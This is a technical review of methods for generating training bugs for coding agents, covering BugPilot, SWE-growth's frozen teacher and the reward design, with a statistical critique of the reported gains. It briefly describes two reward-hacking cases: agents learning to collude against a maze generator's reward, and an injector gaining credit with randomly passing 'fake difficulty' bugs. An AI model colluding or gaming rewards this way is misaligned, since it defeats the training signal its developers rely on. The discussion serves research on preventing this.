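Another approach is to collect bugs that a model introduces by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to invent new features and add them to existing software without breaking anything. If existing tests failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they also asked the model to plant subtle bugs on purpose. Wei and colleagues used real repositories and the fixer's own failed repairs for a similar reason.

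Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the deliberate ones. Sonwane and colleagues then took a 32B model already trained on other bugs and trained it further on about 1,200 successful repairs of either accidental or deliberate bugs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.9% to 51.9% with the accidental bugs and didn't change with the deliberate ones. The same training on accidental bugs lowered a 14B model's score from 41.1% to 40.4%, so the benefit is uncertain.

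The accidental bugs also had a more realistic mix of types, while the deliberate ones were mostly errors in stored state or accidental changes to shared data. But the prompt for deliberate bugs had suggested those types, so the narrow range may be due more to the prompt than to planting bugs on purpose. The accidental bugs were also not realistic in every way, since they changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real issues in SWE-bench Verified.

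This method has no trained injector, so nothing adjusts the bugs' difficulty to the fixer's ability. Sonwane and colleagues also point out that the supply of bugs may shrink as models improve, because better models break fewer things by accident.

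## Bugs too hard to learn from, and a teacher that shows they can be fixed

Even a realistic bug is no use for training if the fixer never repairs it. Liang and colleagues found that most of the bugs in their own self-play experiment went unrepaired. Their system, SWE-growth, adds a frozen teacher, a stronger model that also tries to repair each bug. If the teacher succeeds where the fixer fails, the fixer can probably learn to repair the bug, and the teacher's repair can serve as an example.

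### Four failures in a row

Liang and colleagues first measured how much a fixer could learn from planted bugs without help. They took eight software issues in each of four programming languages, had an injector plant bugs in the repaired code, and gave the fixer four attempts at each bug. Of the 63 groups of attempts, 47 had only failures, 3 had only successes, and 13 had both, so 79.4% gave the fixer nothing to learn from. The mixed groups came from only a few of the original issues.

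If the fixer repairs a bug with probability *p*, a group of four attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴. For very hard bugs, *p* is close to zero, so most groups contain only failures and the fixer learns nothing from them.

| Fix rate | Mixed groups with four attempts | Mixed groups with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
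| 25% | 68% | 90% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99% |

By this formula, doubling the number of attempts should nearly double the yield from hard bugs. Liang and colleagues tried this on a later set of bugs. The fixer failed all of its first four attempts on 34.9% of them, and all eight on 32.1%. The extra attempts therefore fixed only 8% of the bugs left after the first four, about what you'd expect if each attempt had a 2% chance of fixing a given bug. Many of these bugs were probably beyond the fixer's ability.

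The problem also occurs outside self-play. *DiffGate* (2026) reports that even with sixteen attempts per task, 59–74% of coding tasks gave no signal later in training.

### What the teacher's success shows

The validity check guarantees that a repair exists, because the original code passes the tests, but not that a model could find it. The teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, works with the same task description, tools and time limits as the fixer, so its successes are evidence that a model of similar size can fix these bugs.

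The teacher repaired 17 of the 47 failed bugs at least once in four attempts, and 9 of them at least twice. After 12 training steps on the teacher's repairs, the fixer tried five of these bugs again, and three of the five groups became mixed. Luck probably doesn't explain this, because four extra attempts helped little in the other test. But five bugs is a tiny sample, and the fixer may have trained on repairs of those same bugs.

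*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea. Its task generator built mazes and was rewarded with the difference between two agents' scores. If a maze has no way out, both agents fail and the generator gets no reward. But the second agent was trained as the generator's ally, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the two learned to collude. A frozen teacher can't learn to cooperate with an injector, although the injector might still find bugs that this particular teacher happens to be good at fixing.

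### Two ways into training

SWE-growth uses the results to decide what the fixer should do with each bug.

- **Imitation:** if the fixer failed all four attempts and the teacher succeeded in at least two, the fixer learns to copy the teacher's successful repairs.
- **Reinforcement learning:** after this imitation, the fixer tries the bugs again. A bug qualifies if the new attempts are mixed and the teacher's fix rate is higher than the fixer's.

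The injector receives a reward of 1 for a bug that qualifies for either kind of training and 0 for a valid bug that doesn't. It receives -1 for breaking the repository altogether and -0.4 for less serious rule violations.

Under this reward, a bug that the teacher can repair but the fixer never does can score as high as one the fixer repairs half the time. Wei and colleagues' reward would penalize the first bug. In SWE-growth, the teacher's ability sets the upper limit on difficulty.

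The teacher also reduces what the injector gains from fake difficulty. Suppose the injector plants a bug whose tests pass at random, with the same probability for both models. With one set of four attempts by each model, the bug would qualify at most about 36% of the time, whatever probability the injector chose. By comparison, a bug that the fixer repairs 25% of the time and the teacher 75% would qualify about 87% of the time.

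### How firm the improvement is

Liang and colleagues started from 101 resolved issues, none from repositories in the test sets. The fixer was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. Before the game, they trained it to imitate successful repairs by another model, Kimi K3. The results count this warm-up as round 0, so only two of the three rounds are rounds of the game.

The table gives the share of SWE-bench Pro issues resolved, with the standard deviation over three test runs. The untrained fixer scored 27.7 ± 1.3%.

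| Method | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a teacher | 28.2 ± 1.1% | 28.6 ± 1.3% | 29.1 ± 1.3% |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs | 28.4 ± 1.4% | 29.2 ± 1.1% | 29.9 ± 1.4% |
| SWE-growth | 28.5 ± 1.3% | 30.2 ± 1.1% | 31.7 ± 1.1% |

The first row is the team's own version of Self-play SWE-RL, which gained far more in the original study with a different model.

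With three test runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about one point. SWE-growth's total rise of 3.2 points from round 0 to round 2 and its final lead of 2.6 points over self-play without a teacher are therefore probably more than test noise. The separate steps of 1.7 and 1.5 points are less certain, and the 0.9-point rise in the first row could easily be chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement on a similar benchmark takes about nine runs per system.

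The 1.8-point lead over self-play with the teacher's repairs is weaker evidence than its reported statistical significance suggests. The test compared three pairs of runs, so a lead of this size would pass at the usual 5% level (two-sided) only if the three differences had a standard deviation below about 0.7 points. If the runs were independent, the spreads in the table would imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

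These spreads come from testing the same trained model repeatedly, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the model were trained again. Other experiments in the paper partly address this, because the methods ranked in the same order in separate training runs, which is better evidence than the significance test. When Liang and colleagues retrained all three methods with eight attempts per bug, SWE-growth scored 28.6%, 30.3% and 32.0% over the three rounds, while self-play without a teacher scored 28.3%, 28.8% and 29.2%. Without the warm-up, SWE-growth reached 30.5% and self-play with the teacher's repairs reached 29.4%.

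But the fixer got surprisingly little training. In round 1, it imitated 36 examples over five updates, and reinforcement learning added nine more updates. The reported learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the team used Adam, the usual optimizer, 14 updates at that rate would move each trained weight by roughly a millionth or less. It's hard to see how such a small change could add 1.7 points. The rate may be a misprint, but if it is correct, noise becomes a more plausible explanation for the gain.

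OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, for example because the tests require details missing from the task descriptions. All the methods faced the same tasks, so the broken ones don't obviously favour SWE-growth. SWE-growth also scored higher on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with 17.2% against 13.1% for self-play without a teacher.

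The gains soon levelled off. With further rounds, SWE-growth reached 32.0% from the original 101 issues and 33.3% from 1,000.

### What the teacher contributed

Liang and colleagues tested the requirement that the teacher do better than the fixer by varying which bugs they used for reinforcement learning. Within each round, every version started from the same model and used the same imitation training.

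| Bugs used for reinforcement learning | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed results, teacher better than fixer | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| All bugs with mixed results | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Random choice of mixed bugs, same number as the first row | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| Mixed results, teacher worse than fixer | 28.1% | 29.8% |

Dropping the requirement lowered scores by only 0.3 and 0.7 points, which is within the noise. Scores were still higher with the requirement in both rounds and on TerminalBench, so it probably helps a little, but most of the benefit seems to come from having mixed results.

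The teacher's repairs helped mainly at the start. Removing imitation lowered the score from 30.2% to 28.5% in round 1, but only from 31.7% to 31.4% in round 2. By then the fixer could presumably repair enough bugs to learn from its own attempts.

*CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from choosing tasks that a stronger model solves and a weaker one doesn't. A model wrote command-line tasks and revised them to meet this condition. All the tasks had passed validation, but only 19% met the condition before revision, compared with 96% afterward. A 30B model scored 30.71% on TerminalBench 2.1 after training on solutions to the revised tasks, and 17.60% after training on solutions to tasks that had only passed validation. The stronger model also wrote the training solutions, so some of the gain may come from having more successful solutions to copy.

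### The injector's bugs became easier

Liang and colleagues also tested the same fixer and teacher on bugs from a frozen injector and from one trained with the new reward. The fixer repaired 8.7% of the frozen injector's bugs on all four of its attempts, and 24.0% of the trained injector's. For the teacher, the share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. The trained injector's bugs were thus easier for both, whereas Choi and colleagues' injector planted harder bugs as it trained.

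Easier bugs can be an improvement when most existing ones are too hard. In one example from React Redux, a library that connects parts of a web page to shared data, the trained injector deleted the code that signals when the data has changed. The fixer repaired this bug in two of four attempts and the teacher in all four. The fixer had also repaired the frozen injector's bug in the same library twice, but the teacher had repaired it only once.

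Among bugs with mixed results, the teacher did better than the fixer on all 9 from the trained injector and on 6 of 10 from the frozen one. The reward encourages this, although chance alone would produce a split that favourable about one time in twenty. The trained injector did not produce more bugs with mixed results, and it produced many more that the fixer always repaired, for which it gets no reward. So the injector probably learned to plant bugs that the teacher fixes better than the fixer does, but there is no sign that it kept raising the difficulty as the fixer improved.

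### When no stronger model is available

At the listed prices, the teacher's attempts over all the rounds cost only about $15. The bigger problem is that the method needs a model that can repair bugs the fixer can't, and a developer training the strongest model available may not have one.

The teacher may not have to be stronger than the fixer overall. Liang and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, which resolved 192 of the 731 benchmark issues, compared with 199 for the untrained fixer. On the 688 issues that all three models completed, the trained fixer resolved 208, the untrained fixer 195 and the teacher 192. The trained fixer's gain of 13 issues is 1.9 percentage points, which could be noise. With a much stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fixer finished at 31.1%, no better than with the default teacher.

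Another option is to use a copy of the fixer as the teacher and give it extra information. With planted bugs, the original code is always available. In *SWE-Ladder* (2026), a copy of the model is given the correct repair and guides the model's training at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks solved on the first attempt from 9.6% to 10.4%, and adding this guidance raised it to 12.4%.

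*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to reward the model that sets the tasks. This model writes a game and a short hint that must not give away the answer, and earns more if the hint helps the player. The reward also favours games that the player wins 40–60% of the time without the hint. A 30B model trained this way averaged 58.3 on eight reasoning and coding tests, compared with 53.0 for training on the best fixed set of games.

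Hints are a weaker test than a separate teacher because they can make an otherwise unsolvable task solvable. A model that sees the original code could undo even a bug whose tests pass at random, and a model that knows the secret factors of a large number could spot a false claim about them. In both cases, the gap between success with and without the hint would be large, even though the fixer or critic could never learn to succeed without it.
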